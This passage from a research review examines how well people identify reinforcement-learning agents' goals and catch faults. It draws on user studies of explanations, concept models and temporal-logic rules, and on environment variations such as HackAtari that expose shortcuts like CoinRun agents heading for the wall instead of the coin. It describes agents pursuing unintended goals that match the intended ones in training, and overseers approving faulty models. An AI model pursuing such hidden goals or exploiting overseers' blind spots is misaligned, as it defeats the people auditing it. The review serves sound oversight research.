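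In their abstract, Towers and colleagues count only one method as better than chance, although three of the four scored above 25%. They explain in their discussion that a method had to do significantly better than chance for every goal, and only the videos did. When the goals are pooled, the reward forecast also beats chance, with 140 correct answers where guessing would give about 100. Treating the answers as independent, that is more than four standard errors above chance, while the next-action sentences, with 115, are less than two above it. The stricter, per-goal standard is the right one for an audit, because a method that helps people recognise one goal but leaves them guessing at the rest would be useless when the goal is unknown.

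### Confidence and accuracy

Participants were often confident when they had little reason to be. With the importance maps, they called themselves confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and about 24% of those were right. With the next-action sentences, the "very confident" answers were right only 20.8% of the time. Confidence was more informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. (Five "very unconfident" answers break the pattern, as four of them were correct.)

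People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how well they identified the goal. They said they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but identified the goal far less often from the sentences. They rated the reward forecast lowest on understanding and ease of use, although it had the second-highest accuracy. An auditor therefore can't choose between explanation methods by asking readers which one they understood. Many papers still rely on such ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, assesses its causal explanations by asking participants about their understanding and trust.

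The best participant got 9 of 16 questions right. Some of the low accuracy may be due to the study's design. Several participants said the task or the explanations had confused them, the study had no attention checks after the start, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly. A model using participants' prior knowledge of AI and the game, age, gender and education explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

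The agents worked from pixels, and none of the four explanations showed participants a list of objects or a rule about them, so the study doesn't test whether object-centric states make goals easier to identify. It does provide a baseline of 53%, which came from showing participants a clip of the agent playing. A readable policy would have to improve on that.

### Asking which object matters

An earlier experiment tested something close to goal identification. For *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three pixel-based agents on Pac-Man with rewards that favoured eating blue ghosts, eating power pills or staying alive. Participants saw five typical moments from each agent's play, with the action it took, and selected up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and also choosing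 Pac-Man did not count as wrong.

Participants without further help averaged 0.8 points out of 3. A second group also saw counterfactual images, which are altered versions of each moment meant to make the agent act differently. For example, an agent that takes a detour but would go straight if a ghost were removed is probably avoiding the ghost. This group averaged 1.65 points, and a third group that saw images from an older method averaged 1.18.

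The improvement is encouraging, but the true effect is probably a little smaller. The new method's images produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. Huber and colleagues also excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, a rule that couldn't apply to the group that saw none. The analysis included all 30 people in that group but only 23 of the 30 recruited for the new method, so the new method's group may have been left with more careful participants.

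Here too, people with the new images understood the agents better but were no more satisfied than those without. They were also no better at choosing an agent to play for them when the goal was to survive longer or score more points.

Knowing which object is important to an agent also doesn't fully identify its goal. "Ghosts" would be the right answer both for an agent that flees from them and for one that runs into them to lose a life.

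*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a program to turn the structured state of a grid-world into text describing the objects and their positions. A language model then summarised 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour. Participants identified agents from these summaries at least as well as from selected video clips. But two of the three agents in the main environment had the same goal, unlocking a door, and differed in how far they could see. The third acted at random. Participants could therefore tell these agents apart without working out any agent's goal.

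### Predicting the next action

Most user studies test whether people can predict an agent's next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) notes that such predictions are easy to check but may also be easy to guess, and that they reveal little about an agent that takes hundreds of actions to reach its goal. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), for example, 50 people had to work out a Ms. Pac-Man agent's action from a decision tree with conditions like "feature 13 ≤ 0.81", where the features are unnamed outputs of an image network. A participant could get every action right by comparing numbers, without knowing whether the agent's goal was to eat dots or ghosts.

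In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) gave a Ms. Pac-Man agent extra input layers marking each type of object. They measured an object's importance by painting over it and recording how the agent's expected reward changed. Forty participants then judged whether the resulting maps belonged to a video they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a modest result for a task that only involves matching maps to a video.

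The following year, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) asked 124 people without AI training to predict an agent's moves in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. Participants made their prediction, saw what the agent did, and then received one of four treatments: importance maps, reward bars, both, or neither. The maps showed how much properties such as an object's health, or whether it was friendly or an enemy, influenced the agent. The bars divided the agent's expected reward into six named types, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged".

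At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had both reward bars and maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who had neither. Considered separately, the reward bars had a clear effect, while the effect of the maps was only marginally significant. The results for predicting the agent's choices were less consistent. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, as in two decisions where it attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. In three other decisions, people with both aids did worst and people with neither did best, apparently because those with both tried to use too much information.

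The agent in this study had learned to expect large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. This is close to what an auditor would look for, but only eight participants noticed it, all of whom had reward bars. A breakdown into named quantities can therefore help people find a fault, although most participants who saw the breakdown still missed it. The study used one agent, whose only objective was to maximise its score, so participants never had to decide between rival goals.

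Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested explanations built from rules over named features. In their search-and-rescue simulation, some agents clear rubble as soon as they find it, while others explore every room first. The method distils an agent's behaviour into a decision tree, and a language model then explains the current decision path in prose. The 29 participants' odds of correctly predicting the next action were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, and about 18 times as high as with the same path written out mechanically. This suggests that participants did worse with the bare rules than with no explanation.

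In a separate test, GPT-4 had to explain moments that fitted either strategy. When the agent was exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases from the decision path, but in none from samples of the agent's states and actions. Without the path, it tended to assume that the agent was clearing rubble and rescuing victims, much as people assumed that a Ms. Pac-Man agent wanted to survive. This is the best sign in these studies that rules over named features can correct a reader's assumptions about an agent's behaviour. But the reader was a language model, the researchers had written the policies by hand, and the test included no pixel-based agents.

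The human participants were easier to mislead. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy, but they liked it at least as much as the accurate one because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably spot invented facts.

### Learning to play and finding the cause of a failure

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, measured whether explanations help people play better themselves. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent with or without explanations, then played three more. In Connect 4, a typical explanation for playing column 4 was that it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". Among 75 participants in five groups, those given such explanations improved significantly more than those given no explanation, only the move, or the move and its estimated value.

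In a Lunar Lander study with 105 participants in seven groups, the full list of concepts didn't help. Scores rose significantly only when the system both left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions. Even a correct explanation in human terms can evidently contain too much information for people to use.

The larger problem for a goal audit is that the explanations assume the agent has the intended goal. Das and colleagues wrote rules that assign concepts to moves, and trained a network to retrieve the matching explanation for each situation. They required every concept to relate to the task's goal, and took the Lunar Lander concepts from the game's reward function. If an agent moved towards the landing pad for some unrelated reason, the explanation would still be that the move brought it closer to the centre. Such explanations can teach someone the game but hide the fact that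 the agent has the wrong goal.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify why an agent had failed. The agent had learned to make coffee in a small virtual world that never changed during training. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object and showed 70 participants a video of the result with four snapshots. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image, generated by the agent's world model, of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants named the cause by combining one of four objects with one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

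| Change to the environment | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Essential object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

These large gains came from images rather than symbols. But participants already knew that the agent was supposed to make coffee, so they were diagnosing a failure rather than identifying a goal. The last kind of change is the most relevant to an audit, because the agent went wrong when an object it didn't need disappeared, which suggests that it had been relying on that object as a shortcut. Even with the generated images, nearly three quarters of participants missed this.

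### The missing experiment

No study has yet compared how well people identify the goals of object-centric agents and matching pixel-based agents. Experiments in which people check temporal-logic rules or correct errors in concept models don't make this comparison. Researchers could adapt the Ms. Pac-Man study by training several agents of each type for each of its four goals, using the same algorithm, and then testing how well people identify the goals of agents with similar skill. Such matched training is practical, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) already compares Atari agents that differ only in their input.

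The object list would have to include the maze, which OCAtari omits. The features should also be the same for all four goals. If they differed, a feature such as "distance to nearest blue ghost" might appear only in the ghost-eater's rules because a designer had put it there, and it would reveal that agent's goal.

Participants would be randomly assigned to one of four groups. All four groups would see a clip of play, since that is the baseline explanations must improve on, and two would also get an explanation.

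| Agent | Clip only | Clip and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based | A | B: importance map or reward forecast |
| Object-centric | C | D: rules over named objects |

If each letter stands for the share of goals that the group identifies correctly, the extra benefit of the readable rules is

$$(D-C)-(B-A)$$

Comparing only D with B would not be enough, because object-centric agents might simply behave more distinctively. Comparing C with A would show whether they do.

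The answer key needs more care than in the original study, which treated the training reward function as the agent's goal. By that standard, someone who correctly said that the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall would be marked wrong. The researchers should first test each agent in altered mazes to establish its goal. They should also include some agents that pursue a goal other than the rewarded one, perhaps by rewarding dots in mazes where the last dots always lie beside energy pills. The answer choices would include the rewarded goal, the goal the agent pursues, and "none of these".

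Participants would need practice with the vocabulary. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people queried a driving agent using named relations, and some confused "Behind" with "In Front Of". Besides naming the goal, participants should predict the agent's behaviour in new mazes, as people did with robots in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). This would show whether people who picked the right label could use it to predict what the agent does.

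The experiment does not need to be very large. Detecting a rise from 53% to 65% between two groups, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, requires about 260 independent answers per group. The formula involves a comparison of two gains, which roughly doubles the requirement to 520 per group. At ten questions each, that means about 210 people in total, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar.

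## How well people catch errors in readable rules and concept models

In a goal identification test, people pick an agent's goal from a short list. An auditor usually has no such list and has to notice that something is wrong with a policy that may look sensible. Several experiments have measured how well people catch errors when they can see the rules, concepts or calculations behind a decision. None of them involved a trained agent's goal, but they test a skill that a goal audit depends on.

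### Formal rules for a grid-world team

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Here is an invented rule of this kind:

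$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(d_{\text{red}}>1)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,25]}(\text{at flag})\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[26,30]}(\text{at home})$$

G means "at every step in this period", F means "at some step in this period", and ∧ means "and". The rule therefore requires the blue agent to stay more than one square away from every red agent for the first 20 steps, reach the flag by step 25, and be at home at some point between steps 26 and 30. A rule counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Many routes that follow this rule win, but it is invalid because it also lets the agent walk into a red agent at step 21.

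Rules in the research literature can be harder to follow. Siu and colleagues quote this one, which a program had learned from data, as a simple case:

$$(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)\vee(\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_3)$$

$$\varphi_1=\mathbf{G}_{[470,491]}(z<1.69),\quad \varphi_2=\mathbf{G}_{[473,490]}(v_y\ge 3.31),\quad \varphi_3=\mathbf{F}_{[473,491]}(y<10.54)$$

It means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491.

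After practice with feedback, each participant judged 30 combinations of a rule and a starting position. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that a plan could satisfy it and still lose. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and calling every rule valid would have scored about 50%, since half of the rules were valid.

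Participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not (Cohen's d = 0.82, a large effect), but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the blue team to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In an audit, approving a rule that could lead to failure is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although all the rules in the experiment were fairly short.

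Participants who knew more about formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who called themselves familiar with the field were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right. An expert's confidence in a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether the rule is safe. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy when people tried to identify goals from importance maps.

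The researchers also looked for evidence for the common claim that such rules are interpretable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, but none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Concept models that give advice

A concept bottleneck model should be easier to check than a formula, because each concept is a simple claim about the case at hand. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies with 705 participants. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

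One group of participants worked alone, and a second saw the model's answer. A third saw the answer together with six concepts, such as "striped chest", each marked as present or absent. A fourth could also click on a concept to change it and see whether the model's answer changed. The table gives the share of correct classifications.

| Help from the model | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
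|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the two columns to their left, and rounding could put them off by up to 5 points.

In both studies, people who saw concepts were more accurate overall than people without help. In the bird task, this was because they followed the model more often when it was right. When it was wrong, they probably did worse than people who had never seen its answer. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between unaided participants and those with fixed concepts comes close (p = 0.058). Auditors care most about cases where the model is wrong, and there the concepts gave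 people no visible advantage.

Results were better for the emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only its answer (55%). But unaided participants did about as well on these emails as those who saw the concepts. So the concepts seem to have kept people from being misled by a wrong answer, without helping them find errors they would have missed on their own.

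About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). The group as a whole changed wrong concept values more often than right ones, but left most of the wrong ones unchanged. It changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones in the email study, and 33% and 5% in the bird study.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited a concept, accuracy in the interactive bird group rose to 86%, significantly higher than when people saw only the model's answer. On the birds that the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. The researchers acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with, but they doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference with the emails.

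They conclude that concept models help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to recognise, and when people actively use them. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but the two tasks differed in familiarity, subject and clarity of concepts, so the studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Blackjack players and dermatologists

Blackjack is closer to what an agent does, because each decision is a move in a game. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with move recommendations from a concept bottleneck model. Its concepts described the cards, including the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half of the participants had a less accurate model, trained on aces and sevens in a different style from the ones in the game.

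Players who could see the concepts agreed with the model and chose the best move more often than players who saw only its advice. With the accurate model, they were right 91.0% of the time, against 84.6% for the advice-only group. Only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so. Players agreed with the model in 87% of the games in which they changed a concept and 77% of the others, but they weren't significantly more accurate in the games with changes. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions often increased trust and that this trust was sometimes misplaced.

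In a second experiment, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten images with help from a model that was right about seven. They agreed with the model 82% of the time when they left its concepts alone, which was more often than it was right, and agreed with its original answer 66% of the time when they changed a concept. The researchers take this as a sign that interventions help people trust a model to the right degree. But clinicians presumably change concepts mostly when they already disagree with a diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

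The clinicians made 93 changes to concepts, and only 14 of them altered the model's diagnosis. An auditor could take this as a sign that the model gave little weight to the concepts the clinicians thought worth correcting. In the Blackjack game, people's changes improved the less accurate model's recommendations or left them about as good, but made the accurate model's recommendations worse.

These experiments were small, with 13 players in each Blackjack group. Bogani and colleagues also object that players had to use a sliding scale for facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

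### When people can see the calculation

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the final price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception.

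The model added $350,000 for every bathroom. This worked well for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also invented one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its price. People who could see the model's numbers had enough information to spot this, yet in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see the numbers.

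The same participants had shown that they understood the model. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature version were the best at predicting its prices. So an auditor who can correctly predict a policy's next action may still not notice that the action is a mistake.

In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing its numbers disappeared. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, where people did not price the apartments first. Some participants in that experiment saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people who saw the model's numbers corrected the price about as much as people who didn't see them.

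The researchers had found the flaw by reading the model. They noticed how much it added for a bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit this. A readable model can evidently help someone trying to break it, even if it distracts someone using it to price apartments. An auditor gets this benefit only by reading a policy to find a situation where it fails.

### Why people approve faulty models

These results support three explanations of false confidence, to different degrees.

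People tend to approve what looks orderly, and the capture-the-flag study measured this tendency. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among 12 people who checked the work of an AI agent that uses a web browser. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's steps looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw the steps as a flowchart, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

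Siu and colleagues suggest that people do this because they look for one plan that works and then stop, but this is still conjecture. A reader of the invented rule above might picture a safe route to the flag and back, and approve the rule without checking what else it permits.

Too much detail may also draw attention away from the case itself. People who saw the price model's workings corrected its mistakes less, and a warning removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the explanation, but nobody measured what participants were paying attention to. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they found that people who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model did worst at predicting its output and at pricing ordinary apartments. But seeing the numbers still hurt performance in the fourth experiment, which used only two-feature models,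 so having many features can't be the whole explanation, and keeping a policy short may not prevent the problem.

The third explanation is that readers infer an agent's goal from the familiar names in its rules. Someone who reads "if the coin is to the right, move right" may assume that the agent is after the coin, although the rule would work equally well for an agent heading for the wall. This is conjecture for agents. The closest evidence comes from experiments in the 1990s by Rick Vinter and colleagues, summarised by Siu and colleagues. Computer scientists trained in a formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world. Researchers could test the idea on agents by giving some readers the same policy with "coin" replaced by "object 3".

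In the bird study, Bogani and colleagues renamed some concepts to make them easier to understand, but at least one new name was misleading. The concept the model had learned from the label "brown crown" appeared on screen as "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. Participants who checked it against the photograph were looking for a tuft, while the model's training labels had described a colour. The fault was in the name, not in what the unit contained, so this isn't leakage. The mismatch may be one reason people caught so few of the model's errors, but the study didn't measure its effect.

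### Training and better interfaces

These participants were new to the task and might have done better with practice or better tools. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, tested part of this possibility with 55 participants. In its game, a blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep its distance from the red agents. Participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would average 50% correct.

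A control group only gave answers. A second group had to support each answer by drawing routes that obeyed the rule, either three that won to call the rule valid or one that lost to call it invalid. A third group did the same and also got automatic feedback on whether each route obeyed the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
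| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent on the task. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Unlike in the original study, participants did not do significantly worse on invalid rules, so the bias towards approval may depend on how researchers set up the task.

The routes people drew partly explain why practice didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were meant to obey. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. So some participants understood a rule well enough to follow it but missed how it could fail, while others correctly rejected a rule using a counterexample that broke it and so proved nothing. This fits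 the conjecture that people stop looking once they have found plans that work. Having to draw three winning routes before approving a rule may even have encouraged them to stop.

The experiment by Hurley and colleagues shows that a brief exercise in a single session isn't enough, but it leaves open what months of practice at finding faults might achieve. They point out that most of the strong results for this style of teaching come from courses that lasted a semester or more.

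The evidence on interfaces is mixed. The warning about unusual apartments worked, but the researchers already knew which apartments would fool the model. An auditor wouldn't know this in advance, although software could flag situations that differ from the training data. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. With the new interface, the participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

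Making people commit to an answer before they see the model's takes little effort, and the third apartment experiment suggests that it helps. The evidence is indirect, though, because that experiment differed from the others in several ways. In a goal audit, auditors could write down what an agent with the intended goal should do in a set of situations before they read the audited agent's policy.

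Other proposals are still untested. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several rules and asking which one is valid, so they can't just approve a single rule they are given. Hurley and colleagues would like to try people whose work involves finding loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants. They also propose software that searches for edge cases and displays them next to the rule. For the invented rule above, such a tool might show a route that runs into a red agent at step 21, so the reader wouldn't have to think of that case.

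## Testing the suspected goal by changing the environment

People often miss flaws in a policy when they read it, but an auditor can also put the agent in a new situation and record what it does. This helps only if the suspected goal and other possible goals would lead to different actions there, and training may not include any such situations.

### Goals that coincide in training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, and along the way they prove a general result about goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two rewards if the same policies are best for both under all the conditions that occur in training. If R is the intended reward, R′ a rival and S the set of training conditions, this means

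$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\sigma)=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R'}(\pi;\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

An agent that always maximizes R′ also maximizes R during training, so it gets a perfect score. A training method that could produce any agent with a perfect score may therefore produce this one, which will fail by the standard of R wherever the two rewards diverge. Real training methods favour some policies over others, and the proof doesn't establish which ones or how often such an agent results.

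The proof covers methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour, whereas an auditor with a readable policy can also see its rules. But the rules alone may not settle the question either. Suppose an invented CoinRun agent has two rules:

- If the coin is more than one tile to the right, move right.
- Otherwise, jump right.

The first rule mentions the coin, and on every training level these rules take the agent to it, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training behavior equally well. But if the coin is behind the agent, the second rule applies and the agent jumps away from it. A reader can find this from the rules alone, but only by imagining a coin behind the agent, which never occurred in training, and working out the agent's next move. Doing so is already a test of the policy in a changed environment. With a neural network, or a tree that only imitates one, the auditor has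 to run the policy itself.

### Using the object list to choose a variation

Named objects make it easier to decide what to change. An auditor can record training play, list the features that almost always vary together, and build levels where they vary separately. In CoinRun, the positions of the coin and the end wall would top the list if both were named. In Pong, the rule comparing the two paddles led the researchers to hide the opponent. Without such a list, an auditor can still test many pairs of objects, as Brown and Young did with their pixel agents, but has less guidance about which pairs matter. The list doesn't help with features it leaves out, and the position of the end wall may be one of them.

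Before running the test, the auditor should write down what each candidate goal predicts in each state. Otherwise, the auditor can easily find a reason afterwards why the favoured goal fits.

### Weighing the results of 20 test states

Suppose an auditor suspects that a CoinRun agent heads for either the end wall or the coin. The auditor builds 20 states in which the wall is to the right, the coin is to the left, and the agent can only go left or right. The agent goes right in 17 states and left in three.

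The auditor also knows that 10% of the agent's actions are random. Half of these will match the prediction by chance, so an agent with either goal does what that goal predicts 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the results are under each hypothesis:

$$\frac{P(\text{results}\mid W)}{P(\text{results}\mid C)}=\frac{0.95^{17}\times0.05^{3}}{0.05^{17}\times0.95^{3}}=19^{14}\approx 8\times10^{17}$$

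Even someone who had considered C a million times more likely than W should now favour W by a factor of about 800 billion.

Both hypotheses may still be false, because the ratio only compares them with each other. W doesn't fit especially well, since an agent with this goal would move right 19 times on average, and 17 or fewer times only about 8% of the time. Suppose the three exceptions were the only states with the coin within two tiles. The rule "Go to the coin if it is within two tiles, otherwise go right" would then match all 20 actions and make the results 19³, or 6,859, times as probable as under W. The auditor thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new states.

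"Always go right" makes the same predictions as W in all 20 states, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Adding more states of the same kind would not change that ratio. The auditor needs a level where the wall is not on the right or where the agent can pass through it. Koch and colleagues built a level with a wall the agent could pass through, and their agent kept moving right.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 results are independent. If they are successive frames from one level, the agent's first choice may largely determine the rest, which would make the evidence closer to a single observation.

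### Changing a game through its memory

The source code of the original Atari games is proprietary, so researchers can't edit it to build a new level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* introduces HackAtari, which overwrites values in a game's memory as it runs. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

For one Pong variation, the researchers found the byte that controls the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball, as in the earlier test of the SCoBots. Other variations stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts in Kangaroo, and some change only colours.

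Finding the right bytes is slow work. Delfosse and colleagues avoid it in JAXtari, whose rewritten games let researchers edit the rules directly.

HackAtari mostly uses changes that should make a game easier for a person, or at least no harder. Earlier robustness tests often made games harder, and an agent with the right goal may do badly on a harder game. If people play the changed game as well as before but the agent does much worse, difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the agent's drop in performance.

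### Human players and pixel agents

To check that the variations were easy for people, the researchers recruited players online and gave each one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze.

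The paper's appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The description of the method also gives 128 participants, but the results section gives 134. For the main comparison of agents, the text gives 30 variations, but a figure caption gives 32 and the detailed list contains 32, covering 17 games.

The researchers tested pixel agents trained with six algorithms. Most trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and none trained on the variations. The table shows average scores before and after the change for people and for agents trained with two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

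| Game and change | PPO agent | IMPALA agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid, restricted shooting | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
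| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games, the researchers calculated the performance change, which subtracts what a random player would score:

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|}$$

A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so the PPO agent's margin over random play fell from 38.6 to 5.6 points, or about 85%. All six algorithms did significantly worse across the full set of variations. IMPALA held up best and was still above human level on average, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

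The human comparison is less reliable than it looks in the table. Participants always played the variation last, when they had practised most, and they were beginners at most of these games, with plenty of room to improve. The sample information page in the appendix also tells Freeway players that all the cars have stopped, which the agents had to discover. These problems make it hard to say how much easier the variations were, but they can't explain why an agent that makes 31 crossings of a busy road makes only eight when the traffic has stopped.

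### Object-centric agents

SCoBots, the agents whose decision trees work with named objects and relations, had the smallest performance drop in the study, about 20% overall. Their performance fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* concludes that object-centric states help but are not enough. Object-centric agents of all kinds coped well with changes of colour but still failed under most changes to the gameplay.

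Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues show this pattern in more detail in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with the same algorithm on different inputs, including pixels, a list of objects, and an image with no background and a plain block in place of each object. The table shows the agents' scores in the original game and after the change.

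| Game and change | Pixels | Object list | Plain blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours | 91 → 3 | 86 → 90 | 93 → 94 |
| Breakout, red paddle | 153 → 8 | 34 → 45 | 214 → 229 |
| Freeway, black cars | 32 → 23 | 32 → 31 | 33 → 33 |
| Boxing, fighters swap places | 91 → 57 | 86 → 36 | 93 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 294 → 61 | 253 → 155 | 272 → 100 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 15 → −10 | 18 → −18 | 19 → 7 |
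| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 3,073 → 366 | 2,579 → 463 | 4,264 → 546 |

The first three rows change only colours, and the behaviour of the agents with an object list hardly changed. This stability is a practical advantage, but it comes from their input, which leaves out colour. These agents can't rely on a cue they never receive, so passing a colour test is no evidence that they have the right goal.

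In Pong, the agents with an object list did worst when the opponent froze, while those with plain blocks still won on average, even though the blocks also showed the opponent. The scores varied widely between games, and each figure comes from only three training runs, so the exact ranking may not hold up. Still, as with the first SCoBots, having the ball's coordinates didn't prevent the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suspect that a list of numbers makes it hard to learn how objects relate in space. SCoBots receive these relations directly, which may be one reason they did better.

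### A lower score may only show poor adaptation

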